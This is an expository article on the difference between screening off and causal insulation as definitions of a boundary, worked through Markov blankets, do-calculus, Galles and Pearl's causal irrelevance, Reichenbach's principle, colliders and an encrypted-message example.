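# Screening off and causal insulation: two definitions of a boundary

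## What the two definitions say

A boundary is what separates a system from its surroundings, such as the membrane of a cell, the wall of a house, or the interface of a program. The word has two mathematical meanings, one about information and the other about influence. A boundary *screens off* the inside from the outside if, once the boundary's state is known, observing the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. It *causally insulates* the inside if changing the outside while holding the boundary fixed never changes the inside.

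Screening off comes from probability theory, and causal insulation comes from the theory of causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed largely in the 1990s. Each can hold where the other fails, but they are easy to confuse because they agree in simple cases. Which one matters depends on what the boundary is for.

The letter I stands for the inside, O for the outside and B for the boundary. Each may be a single variable or a set of variables. The lowercase letters i, o and b stand for particular values.

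### A sensor in the window

Take a house with a temperature sensor in the window and a heating controller inside. O is the weather, cold or mild. B is the reading on the sensor. I is the state of the controller, which has the heater either on or off. The weather moves the sensor, the sensor moves the controller, and no other line connects them:

O → B → I

A drawing like this is a directed graph. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is a direct influence that runs from a parent to its child. Following arrows forward from a variable leads to its descendants, and following them backward leads to its ancestors.

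Suppose half of all days are cold. The sensor reads the weather correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the controller follows the sensor 95 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The heater then runs with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 on a cold day and 0.14 on a mild day, so the weather is informative about the heater. But on days when the sensor reads "cold", the heater runs 95 per cent of the time whether the day is actually cold or mild. Once the reading is known, the weather gives no further information about the heater, which means that weather and heater are *conditionally independent* given the sensor.

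Checking such equalities one at a time is tedious in a large graph, but a rule called d-separation lets us find them by inspecting the graph. The rule rests on three patterns, which *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, illustrates with a small example network. In a chain, such as weather → sensor → controller, the two ends depend on each other until we learn the value of the middle variable. In a fork, one variable influences two others. Cold weather lowers the sensor's reading and leads the neighbour to light a fire, so smoke next door goes with a low reading, but the two are independent once we know the weather. In a collider, two variables influence a third. If the heater and the oven both raise the electricity meter's reading, they may be independent of each other, but they become dependent once we know the reading, because if it is high and the oven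 is off, the heater is probably on.

So knowing the middle variable closes a chain or a fork and opens a collider. Knowing a descendant of the collider, such as the electricity bill, also opens it. B d-separates I from O when knowing B leaves no path between them open. Cohen and Parmentier (2019) state in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* that d-separation holds exactly when the conditional independence holds for every probability distribution that fits the graph. A particular distribution may have further independences by numerical coincidence.

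A *Markov blanket* is the smallest set of variables that screens off a given variable from everything else in the model. It consists of the variable's parents, its children, and its co-parents, which are the other parents of its children. When the model includes the meter and the oven, the heating controller's blanket is the sensor (parent), the meter (child) and the oven (co-parent). Fewer variables may be enough to screen off a variable from one particular part of the model. For example, the sensor alone screens off the controller from the weather. Cohen and Parmentier define a blanket "in the direction of" a chosen set as the one nearest to the variable among all the minimal sets that separate the variable from the chosen set.

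All this concerns what an observer can learn. To ask what happens when somebody interferes, one needs a model of how each variable gets its value. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, builds a structural causal model from four things: background variables U that the model does not explain, the variables it does explain, one function for each explained variable that fixes its value from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over U. For the house the functions are:

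- O = u₁, the weather;
- B = O, or its opposite if the sensor errs (u₂ = 1);
- I = "on" when B is "cold" and "off" when B is "mild", or the reverse if the controller misfires (u₃ = 1).

An intervention, written do(b), replaces the function for B with the constant b and leaves the other functions alone. For example, if someone straps an ice pack to the sensor, it reads "cold" whatever the weather. When the sensor reads "cold" without an intervention, the day is cold with probability 0.9. When the ice pack causes the reading, the probability stays at 0.5, because the ice pack carries no information about the weather.

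*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) gives the general method for such calculations. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, here P(o) × P(b | o) × P(i | b). Setting a variable replaces its factor. An ice pack on the sensor replaces P(b | o), and putting up a refrigerated tent around the house as well also replaces P(o). P(i | b) remains 0.95 with or without the tent, so both definitions hold in this house.

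### The two formulas

B *screens off* I from O when, for every i and for all b and o that occur together,

P(i | b, o) = P(i | b).

B *causally insulates* I from O when, for every i, b and o,

P(i | do(b), do(o)) = P(i | do(b)).

The second definition is written like the first, but with a do() around every b and o, which may be part of why people confuse them. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) restates: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if somebody acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Screening off belongs to the first level and causal insulation to the second. Nobody can answer questions on the two higher levels from associations alone, so no amount of passive data can show whether causal insulation holds unless somebody adds assumptions about the causes.

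A third notion, *unit-level influence*, is counterfactual. It is defined for a fixed background u, which amounts to one particular day with all its accidents. There is unit-level influence if a different O would have given a different I on that day, with B set to the same value. It can exist even when the overall distribution of I doesn't change, because the days on which changing O switches I on may balance the days on which it switches I off.

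### Causal irrelevance and its rules

The insulation formula goes back to Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, who wanted a logic for statements of the form "changing this will not affect that, if a third thing stays fixed". They call the relation causal irrelevance. In the letters used here, their probabilistic definition is

P(i | do(b), do(o)) = P(i | do(b), do(o′)) for any two values o and o′.

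Causal irrelevance compares one setting of the outside with another. The insulation formula above compares a setting of the outside with leaving it alone, and Galles and Pearl point out that it is the stronger of the two. In their example, U is a hidden fair coin, O copies U unless somebody sets it, and I equals 1 exactly when O matches U. If nobody sets O, I is always 1. If somebody sets O to either 0 or 1, it matches the coin only half the time, and P(I = 1) drops to 0.5. Switching between the two settings makes no difference, so O counts as causally irrelevant to I, even though setting it at all lowers P(I = 1). An inside that reacts like that is badly insulated, and this is a good reason to use the stronger formula for boundaries.

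*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) uses a notation that brings the two definitions closer together by expressing causal insulation as a conditional independence. Each variable has a switch. The switch F_O has one position for each value to which somebody might force O, plus an idle position in which O follows its usual causes. Causal insulation then means that I is independent of F_O, given B, when the switch of B is not idle. Screening off makes I independent of the outside itself, whereas insulation makes I independent of what anyone does to the outside. Galles and Pearl's weaker relation leaves out the idle position of F_O.

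Insulation mostly does not obey the usual rules of independence. Conditional independence obeys five rules, called the graphoid axioms, and Galles and Pearl tested each of them on causal irrelevance. They split some of the rules into two versions, depending on whether the pair of variables in the rule is on the affected side (I₁ and I₂) or on the side that somebody changes (O₁ and O₂). Every statement in the table is relative to a boundary B. A variable "joins the boundary" when somebody observes it, in the case of independence, or sets it, in the case of causal irrelevance.

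| Rule | Content | Conditional independence | Causal irrelevance, any model | Causal irrelevance, stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If O is irrelevant to I, then I is irrelevant to O | holds | fails | fails |
| Decomposition | What holds for a pair holds for each member | holds | holds for an inside pair, fails for an outside pair | holds for both |
| Weak union | If O is irrelevant to I₁ and I₂ together, it is irrelevant to I₁ once I₂ joins the boundary | holds | fails | holds |
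| Contraction | If O is irrelevant to I₁, and to I₂ once I₁ joins the boundary, it is irrelevant to both together | holds | fails | holds |
| Intersection | If O is irrelevant to I₁ once I₂ joins the boundary, and to I₂ once I₁ joins it, it is irrelevant to both together | holds if all combinations of values have positive probability | fails for an inside pair, holds for an outside pair | holds for both |

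Symmetry aside, the failures in the fourth column come from contrived models, as Galles and Pearl admit, but the failure of weak union is relevant to boundaries. Suppose a guard bit B copies a hidden code K, which is set by a fair coin flip, and I equals 1 if O is 1 and B differs from K, and 0 otherwise. In normal operation B always matches K, so I is always 0 and setting O has no effect on it. If someone instead sets B to a fixed value, B differs from K half the time, and in those cases O determines I. In this model, holding the boundary fixed allows the outside to influence the inside. The insulation formula therefore tests a system under conditions that may never arise when it runs undisturbed.

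The stronger formula also fails to satisfy the outside version of intersection. Let O₁ and O₂ copy two separate hidden coins, and let I equal 1 when both match their coins or neither does. Undisturbed, I is always 1. If O₂ is set, the chance that I equals 1 is 0.5, and setting O₁ as well leaves it there. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so each part is irrelevant while the other is fixed, but setting both lowers the chance from 1 to 0.5.

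Transitivity, another plausible rule, also fails. The outside can affect a boundary, and the boundary can affect the inside, without the outside affecting the inside. Galles and Pearl give a model that fits the house with little change. The weather raises the sensor reading by 0 or 1, something hidden raises it by 0 or 2, and the controller switches on when the reading exceeds 1. The weather affects the sensor and the sensor affects the controller, but the weather never affects the controller, because the hidden factor alone determines whether the reading exceeds 1.

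Galles and Pearl call a causal model *stable* if every causal irrelevance in it survives any change to the functions that keeps their arguments the same. Irrelevance in a stable model therefore depends on which variables each function takes as arguments, not on the particular numbers. They prove that in a stable model O is causally irrelevant to I given B exactly when every directed path from O to I passes through B. The definition is still used in this form, for example in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), which also assumes stability.

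If B intercepts every directed path, then B plus any further variable does too. By the path rule, adding variables to a boundary in a stable model therefore never reduces insulation. Adding a variable can break screening off, even in well-behaved models, because the variable may be a collider, and observing it may open a closed path.

Galles and Pearl also give a deterministic version, which excludes unit-level influence: for every background state u and every setting of the remaining variables, changing O leaves I unchanged. It implies the probabilistic version. They claim that it satisfies all the rules of path interception except transitivity, but the guard bit is a counterexample to one of those rules. O is irrelevant to I and B taken together, since there are no other variables to set. O is not irrelevant to I alone, because the definition then requires a check with B set, and with B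 set, changing O can change I. The rule for decomposing an inside pair therefore fails. The original paper calls the proof of that rule trivial. Bonet's *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (2001, online 2013) proves only a weaker rule, with the extra premise that O is irrelevant to I₁ when I₂ is also fixed.

### Influence has a direction

The first row of the table matters most. Screening off is symmetric because P(i | b, o) = P(i | b) and P(o | b, i) = P(o | b) are both equivalent to P(i, o | b) = P(i | b) × P(o | b). So if the outside gives no further information about the inside once b is known, the reverse is also true. Influence is not symmetric. In Galles and Pearl's example, turning on a sprinkler wets the pavement, but wetting the pavement does not turn on the sprinkler, although the state of either is good evidence about the other.

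A lamp (I) sits in a box that leaks light only outward, even with the lid (B) shut. The lamp is on half the time at random. A photocell (O) on the table outside fires one time in five when the lamp is on, and never when the lamp is off unless other light reaches it. With the lid shut, the probability that the lamp is on is 0.5, but it rises to 1 if the photocell also fires, so the lid does not screen off the lamp from the photocell. If someone makes the photocell fire by shining a torch at it, the probability that the lamp is on stays at 0.5, because the box insulates the lamp from anything outside.

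*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) notes that an intervention on one variable changes the distribution of another only if the first is an ancestor of the second. The photocell is a descendant of the lamp, not an ancestor, so intervening on the photocell does not change the lamp's distribution.

This also explains why the two definitions require different sets of variables as boundaries. Given its parents, a variable has the same distribution under any intervention on the other variables, a property that *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes as unique to the set of parents. Holding the parents fixed is therefore enough to insulate the variable. Screening it off from all other variables also requires knowing its children and its children's other parents, because effects give information about their causes. The lamp has no parents in the model, so nothing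 has to be held fixed to insulate it, but screening it off requires knowing its Markov blanket, which consists of the photocell and the lid.

Anyone who claims that a boundary insulates therefore has to say in which direction. The formula above is for inward influence. For outward influence, the condition is P(o | do(b), do(i)) = P(o | do(b)), which the box does not satisfy.

### Four tests

The two formulas differ in two ways, because O and B are both observed in one and both set in the other. Choosing separately whether to observe or set each variable gives four tests. Each test matches a rule of Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). Rule 1 allows dropping an observation, Rule 2 exchanging an action for an observation, and Rule 3 dropping an action. Each rule applies when a d-separation condition holds in a graph with some arrows removed.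 For Rules 1 and 3, the removed arrows are mainly those pointing into the variables that are set, since these variables no longer depend on their usual causes.

| O | B | Formula | Rule | Sufficient condition: B d-separates I from O in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| observed | observed | P(i ∣ b, o) = P(i ∣ b) (screening off) | Rule 1 | as it stands |
| observed | set | P(i ∣ do(b), o) = P(i ∣ do(b)) | Rule 1 | without arrows into B |
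| set | observed | P(i ∣ do(o), b) = P(i ∣ b) | Rule 3 | without arrows into O, except those into O-variables that are ancestors of B |
| set | set | P(i ∣ do(b), do(o)) = P(i ∣ do(b)) (causal insulation) | Rule 3 | without arrows into B or O |

The sensor in the window passes all four tests. The leaky box fails the two in which O is observed and passes the two in which O is set, whatever anyone does with the lid.

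The exception in the third row applies here because the weather is an ancestor of the sensor reading, so the arrows into O stay. In ordinary operation, a cold reading is evidence of cold weather and therefore of its causes. Once somebody sets the weather, the reading is no longer evidence of either. If one of those causes also acted on the controller, P(i | b) would reflect it and P(i | do(o), b) would not. Cutting the arrows into O would erase this difference from the graph and make the test look safe when it is not.

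Many boundaries are part of feedback loops, which a graph without cycles cannot represent. For example, a heater warms the house, the house warms the window, and the sensor is in the window. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) proves versions of the three rules for models with loops, using a modified separation criterion, so the four tests are not limited to systems where causes run in only one direction.

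### When one definition gives the other

Suppose that B insulates I from O through the wiring, meaning that every directed path from O to I passes through B. Then B also screens off I from O if there are no outward leaks, no hidden common causes and no colliders that B opens. Only these three things could leave a path between them open. An open path without a collider cannot be a directed path from O to I, because B blocks all of those. It must be either a directed path from I to O that avoids B, which is an outward leak, or a fork with a common cause outside B. A path with a collider can be open only if B contains the collider or one of its descendants.

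This argument relies on two standard assumptions. The first is causal sufficiency, which *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) defines as the requirement that a set of variables include every common cause of its members. The second is the causal Markov condition, which allows us to infer that variables are independent in the data if no open path connects them in the graph. A modeller who leaves out a common cause can draw a graph in which B appears to screen off the inside from the outside, even though the two are still dependent given B in the data.

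The same conclusion follows by arithmetic, without assuming that the insulation comes from the graph's structure. If no open path joins O or B to I once the arrows *leaving* O and B are cut, Rule 2 allows an exchange of actions for observations, and P(i | do(b), do(o)) equals P(i | b, o) for every combination that occurs. Insulation makes the left side the same for every o, so the right side is too, which is screening off. The condition on paths is stricter than necessary. For instance, it rules out the chain I → B → O, in which B does screen off the inside.

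Inferring insulation from screening off requires other assumptions. The usual one is *faithfulness*, which holds when every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. It serves the same purpose for observed independence as stability does for causal irrelevance. Under faithfulness, if I and O are independent given B, then B d-separates them, so B intercepts every directed path from O to I, and insulation follows. Without faithfulness, the inference can fail, because an influence may exist without showing up in the conditional probabilities.

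Inferring insulation from screening off also requires that all combinations of b and o occur. If they do, and the condition for Rule 2 holds, the derivation works in reverse too and faithfulness is not needed. If some combinations never occur, the screening-off formula covers fewer cases than the insulation formula, sometimes far fewer. For example, if the sensor in the window never erred, anyone who knew the reading would know the weather, and P(i | b, o) = P(i | b) would hold trivially. It would hold even if a second wire ran directly from an outdoor thermometer to the heating controller. Detecting that wire would require making the reading and the weather disagree, for instance by putting an ice pack on the sensor on a mild day.

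## Dependence without influence: shared causes and shared effects

A boundary can screen off even when a hidden wire carries influence past it. A boundary can also block every influence from outside and still fail to screen off. This can happen when the two sides share a cause, or when they share an effect that somebody has observed. An encrypted message involves both a shared cause and an observed shared effect.

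### Two radios and a wall

Every evening a radio station flips a fair coin and broadcasts the result, U. Two receivers, one on each side of a wall, print what they hear on a slip of paper, and each independently gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. O is the slip outside and I is the slip inside. B is a hatch in the wall, which a caretaker opens or shuts by flipping a coin of his own. Neither receiver responds to the hatch, so it stands apart in the graph:

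O ← U → I  B

Suppose the slip outside reads 1. The station then sent a 1 with probability 0.9, so the slip inside reads 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Someone who has seen only the hatch would put that probability at 0.5. *Conditional mutual information* measures this difference as the number of bits of information one variable provides about another when a third is already known. It is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent given the third. Here it is 0.32 bits, so the wall does not screen off the inside from the outside.

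Suppose someone replaces the slip outside with one that reads 1. The new slip carries no information about the broadcast, so P(I = 1 | do(O = 1)) is 0.5. The wall therefore passes the two tests that set O and fails the two that observe it. Nailing the hatch shut would not remove the dependence, because it comes from the broadcast and does not pass through the hatch.

The leaky box with the lamp inside gave the same results, even though its inside did affect the outside. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing in the other direction, by changing something inside and checking for an effect outside. Switching the lamp on makes the photocell more likely to fire, but rewriting the slip inside the wall does not affect the slip outside.

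The wall loses one of its two passes if the hatch is replaced with a camera that points at the outer slip, misreads it 10 per cent of the time and sends nothing inside. If the camera shows a 1, the station sent a 1 with probability 0.82, and the inner slip reads 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. If someone has forged the outer slip, the camera shows only the forgery, and the probability returns to 0.5. So P(i | do(o), b) differs from P(i | b), and the test that sets O while observing B now fails too. A wall that only registers what is outside therefore passes just one of the four tests, causal insulation.

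### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this pattern into a general rule in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the rule is that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause C. The two events are independent both given C and given its absence, and each is more probable with C than without it.

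The broadcast meets all these conditions. Both slips read 1 with probability 0.41, where independence would give 0.25. Given that the station sent a 1, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and given a 0, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10 per cent chance on others. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent if their illnesses were independent. When the leading lady is ill, the chance that the leading man is also ill rises from 17 to 43 per cent. If someone makes her ill by drugging her tea, his chance stays at 17 per cent, because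 her illness does not affect his.

When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only 0.877. On about one such night in eight, they fell ill from separate causes. The principle explains why the illnesses are correlated in general, but it doesn't establish that the common cause caused them on a particular night.

Another example is a company that installs the same program on a machine inside a wall and a machine outside it, and gives both the same input. Anyone who watches the outer machine can predict what the inner one does, although the two are not connected. The common cause U is their shared source code. Overwriting the outer machine's output does not change the inner machine. Patching the source code before installation would change both machines, but that is an intervention on U.

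Probabilities are hard to apply here because there may be only one pair of programs and no series of trials to count. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) extends Reichenbach's principle to single objects using algorithmic information, which is measured by the length of the shortest program that generates an object. If two objects share significantly more than zero of this information, they have a common past. The match has to be complex. Two people who both write down the first thousand binary digits of π need never have met, because a few lines of code generate the whole string, but a thousand matching lines of idiosyncratic code are hard to explain without copying. Even then, a "common past" may mean that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both, so finding the same code on both sides of a boundary doesn't show whether influence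 crosses it.

Copies, unlike radios, can remain dependent even for someone who already knows U. A person may know the source code line by line without having worked out what it will print, and can then still learn one machine's output from the other's. Some decision theorists therefore draw the unknown result of the computation as a separate node, with an arrow to each machine. An observer who could immediately work out every consequence of the code would not need this node.

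### Making the shared cause part of the boundary

Counting U as part of the boundary restores screening off and makes insulation no worse. Once we know what the station sent, the probability that the slip inside reads 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, and reading the slip outside doesn't change it.

A rough record of U is not enough for the repair, though. Suppose the station keeps a log that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the boundary includes the log instead of U. If the log shows a 1, the inner slip reads 1 with probability 0.82. That probability rises to 0.89 if the outer slip also reads 1, and falls to 0.5 if it reads 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that when a cause has many possible values, lumping them into two groups generally loses the screening off.

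The repair also works only if the boundary includes every common cause, and adding only some of them can open new paths. Suppose the station broadcasts a frost warning if the thermometer in either the outer or the inner garden drops below zero. Each household hears the broadcast and reads the thermometer in its own garden. The broadcast is a common cause of what the two households do, but it is also a common effect of the two thermometers. If we know that the station gave the warning and that the outer thermometer was above zero, we can infer that the inner one was below, so the boundary would have to include one of the thermometers as well.

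Some correlated events may have no earlier cause that screens them off from each other. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory with a genuinely random process that produces a chemical with probability 0.8, and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Given that the process has started, the probability of getting both is 0.8, whereas independence would give 0.64. Nothing earlier determines whether the two products appear, so nothing earlier screens them off. Clark Glymour objects that no such factory exists. That objection is fair if Reichenbach's principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but weak if the principle is meant as a truth about the concept of causation.

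Quantum entanglement is a harder case to dismiss. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. An experimenter's choice of what to measure on one side does not change the probabilities of the results on the other, so in that respect each side is insulated from the other. The encyclopedia reports a proof that no common cause can explain these correlations if it has to meet two further conditions. The first is that, given the common cause, the result on one side does not depend on the choice of measurement on the other. The second is that the common causes are statistically independent of the experimenters' choices. Both conditions concern unobserved events, so the encyclopedia does not count the experiments as strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach.

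Any classical probability model can be extended to a larger one in which every correlation has a common cause. An invented U could therefore repair any boundary on paper, so adding U to the boundary is informative only if U is a real quantity that somebody could measure.

Two quantities can be correlated even when neither influences the other and they have no common cause worth mentioning. Elliott Sober's example is that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so they are correlated in yearly records. The usual defence of Reichenbach's principle is that successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the frequencies in those records do not estimate a probability. The same problem arises in testing a boundary on logs collected over time. If one quantity inside and another outside both drift upward, they will look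 dependent whether or not the boundary blocks influence between them.

The result also depends on where we place the station, U. If it is part of the outside, the wall does not insulate, because setting the broadcast to 1 makes the inner slip read 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the caretaker does with the hatch. If the station is part of the inside, the wall insulates inward, but the inside now affects the outside. If it is part of the boundary, both definitions hold, but the boundary then includes a transmitter on a distant hill. The wall insulates without screening off only if we leave the station out of the inside, the outside and the boundary.

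The best reason to exclude U from the outside is that it lies in the past. If the outside contains only things that somebody could still act on, it excludes the source code from which two programs were once copied, because nobody can change that code now. This reason doesn't apply to a station that is broadcasting tonight, since somebody could still act on it. But a past cause is also an odd thing to include in the boundary. Relatives' medical records are correlated because of shared ancestors, yet nobody would call those ancestors part of the boundary between the records.

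### An alarm that both sides can set off

In the second example the arrows point the other way. Two flats share a wall with a smoke alarm in it, and the alarm sounds if there is smoke on either side. O and I are 1 if there is smoke in the outer and the inner flat respectively. The tenants are careless, so each is 1 with probability 0.5, independently of the other. B is 1 if the alarm sounds, which means that B = O OR I:

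O → B ← I

The alarm sounds in three of the four equally likely combinations, and two of those three have smoke inside, so P(I = 1 | B = 1) = 2/3. If we then learn that the outer flat is clear, the smoke must be inside, and the probability rises to 1. If we instead learn that the outer flat has smoke, that smoke is enough to explain the alarm, and the probability falls to 1/2.

When the alarm sounds, 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain about the inner flat. Looking into the outer flat removes all of this uncertainty in one case out of three and raises it to 1 bit in the other two. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so looking reduces it by an average of 0.252 bits. When the alarm is silent, both flats are clear and there is nothing more to learn. Since the alarm sounds three quarters of the time, the conditional mutual information is 0.75 × 0.252 = 0.189 bits, even though smoke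 in one flat never affects the other.

Pressing the test button makes the alarm sound whatever the tenants are doing, so the dependence between the flats disappears. This boundary therefore passes the two tests that set B and fails the two that observe it. It fails even when O is set and B is observed, because a fire lit in the outer flat could explain the alarm. The alarm is then weaker evidence of smoke in the inner flat, even though the fire has no effect there.

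An observer who cannot press the button may still be able to recognise this case, because the two flats are independent when we ignore the alarm and dependent when we take it into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, among graphs with three variables, only the collider implies exactly this pattern. The opposite pattern, in which a dependence disappears once we know the middle variable, fits a fork and a chain in either direction equally well. Reichenbach hoped to infer the direction of causation from forks, but according to the encyclopedia, colliders would have served him better. Modern search methods such as the PC algorithm look for colliders. The inference assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. If those assumptions hold, the data that show the failure of screening off also show that neither flat influences the other.

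### Why a Markov blanket contains co-parents

The alarm example also shows why a Markov blanket includes co-parents, its least intuitive part. Each child of a variable is a collider between that variable and the child's other parents, so observing the child opens a path to them. The path can be closed only by observing those parents too. In the flats example, the blanket of I consists of the alarm and O. Since O is the whole outside, the blanket has nothing left to screen off.

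In a larger graph the blanket takes in only part of the surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues use a network of twenty variables, two of them observed and eighteen hidden. The blanket of the variable x₁₀ has six members:

- its parents, x₄ and x₅;
- its children, x₁₅ and x₁₆;
- its co-parents, x₉ and x₁₁.

If we knew only the parents and children of x₁₀, x₉ and x₁₁ would still provide information about x₁₀. In a smaller example from the same network, the blanket of x₄ consists of its child x₁₀ and x₅, which is linked to x₄ only through this shared child.

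Blankets of this kind simplify calculation. A common method for estimating hidden variables updates each one by averaging over all the others. For x₁₀ this would mean averaging over seventeen other hidden variables, but the blanket reduces the number to six. Leaving out the co-parents would shorten the calculation further but make it incorrect. Insulating x₁₀, by contrast, only requires holding its two parents fixed.

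*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that some authors use "Markov blanket" for any set that screens off and reserve "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set. Even the smallest set includes the co-parents.

### The hammer in the blanket

Co-parents cause no problems in calculations, but they do when the blanket is treated as the physical edge of a living thing. Writers on the free energy principle, a theory of self-organising systems due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, often treat it this way. They divide the blanket into *sensory states*, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the outside. Parents are sensory and children are active, but co-parents have no obvious place. A later section covers the wider dispute about the theory.

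Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap with a small hammer, a signal runs to neurons in the spinal cord, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, with a command from the brain to the same neurons. In their graph the two routes meet:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← motor command ← patient's intention

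The spinal neurons then move the leg, which somebody else could also move by kicking it.

If the motor command is the inside, its child is the activity of the spinal neurons. That child's other parent is the doctor's hammer, so the hammer belongs to the blanket of the patient's motor command. As with the smoke alarm, this is because the hammer helps us infer the other cause. If the neurons fire and nobody has used a hammer, the patient probably moved the leg on purpose. But the hammer is clearly not part of the patient's body. The same problem arises if we take the spinal neurons as the inside. Their child is the movement of the leg, whose other parent is the other person's kick, so the kick enters the blanket.

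The proposed ways of sorting co-parents also conflict. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) counts both children and the parents of children as active states, which would make the hammer something through which the motor command acts on the world. Friston's 2013 rule, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, makes a blanket state sensory if it is a child of an external state and active if it is not. The hammer is a child of the doctor's intention, so this rule makes it sensory. But no arrow runs between the hammer and the motor command in either direction, so the hammer neither affects the command, as a sensory state would, nor is affected by it, as an active state would be. Other papers leave co-parents out, and the remaining set is a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense only if the graph has no co-parents.

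One could object that the graph is too coarse, because the hammer doesn't touch the spinal cord. It stretches a tendon, the tendon stretches a muscle, and a nerve carries the signal on. In a finer graph, the co-parent of the motor command would be that nerve signal, which is at least part of the patient. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that there is always a still closer cause, so the blanket's location depends on how finely the modeller draws the graph. And although the finer graph takes the hammer out of the blanket, the blanket then runs through the middle of the leg and still doesn't coincide with the skin.

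The blanket also doesn't determine what counts as the inside. In the network of twenty variables, x₉ and x₁₀ have different blankets, so someone has to choose a variable before looking for its blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the boundary between an organism and its environment requires assumptions beyond the definition of a blanket. Their argument is convincing for co-parents. A co-parent is in the blanket because of what an observer could infer from it, which is no reason to think that it belongs to the organism or mediates between the organism and its surroundings.

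### Studying only the survivors

An observer can condition on a collider without noticing. A biologist who collects living cells has already excluded those with burst membranes. If survival depends on both the inside and the outside of the cell, it is a common effect of the two.

Suppose half of all cells live in harsh surroundings and half in mild ones, and that, regardless of where they live, half have strong repair machinery and half have weak. A cell with weak repair in harsh surroundings keeps its membrane with probability 0.1, and every other cell keeps it with probability 0.9. Half of the survivors from mild surroundings then have strong repair, compared with 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent of the survivors from harsh surroundings. Among the survivors, the inside therefore carries 0.13 bits of information about the outside. A biologist may conclude that cells sense and adapt to their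 surroundings, although no cell in this example has done either.

Randomising the environment does not necessarily remove the bias. If the biologist assigns cells to harsh and mild dishes at random and then examines the ones still alive, the figures are again 90 and 50 per cent. The smoke alarm also failed this test, which sets O and observes B. To avoid the bias, the biologist would have to record the repair machinery of every cell before any die, or move the survivors to new dishes at random and compare them there. The dependence disappears in the new dishes because the new surroundings did not affect which cells survived.

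Selection produces no dependence among the survivors if the probability of survival is a factor for the outside multiplied by a factor for the inside. For instance, suppose a cell with strong repair survives in mild surroundings with probability 0.8, and harsh surroundings and weak repair each halve that probability. In both mild and harsh surroundings, two thirds of the survivors then have strong repair. Among the dead cells, however, 25 per cent of those from mild surroundings had strong repair, against 43 per cent of those from harsh ones. Studying only failed boundaries can therefore reveal a dependence that is absent both among the survivors and in the whole population.

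### An encrypted message

In the last example, unlike the earlier ones, the outside influences the inside. It determines the inside completely, and only through the boundary. Someone outside wants to send one bit, O, set by a fair coin flip, to someone inside. They already share a secret key, U, set by another fair coin flip. The sender transmits B = O XOR U, which is 0 if the message and the key are the same and 1 if they differ. The receiver computes I = B XOR U, which equals O.

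O → B → I, with U → B and U → I

The only directed path from O to I runs through B, so B insulates I from O. If someone seizes the channel and transmits a fixed bit b, the receiver decodes b XOR U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability regardless of the sender's message. But B does not screen off I from O. An eavesdropper who reads B in normal operation learns nothing about the message, so P(I = 1 | b) = 0.5, while one who also knows O can determine I with certainty. The conditional mutual information between O and I given B is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a single-bit message.

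The transmitted bit B is a common effect of the message O and the key U. The key is also a common cause of B and the decoded bit I, and it affects I directly. Because B is a collider between O and U, observing B makes O informative about U, and through U about I.

The table gives the probability that I = 1, first without and then with the information that O = 1. Wherever someone observes or sets B, its value is 1.

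| Treatment of O and B | Radios (with hatch) | Smoke alarm | Encrypted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe O, observe B (screening off) | 0.5 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Observe O, set B | 0.5 → 0.82 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Set O, observe B | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.67 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Set O, set B (causal insulation) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Set O, ignore B | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 |

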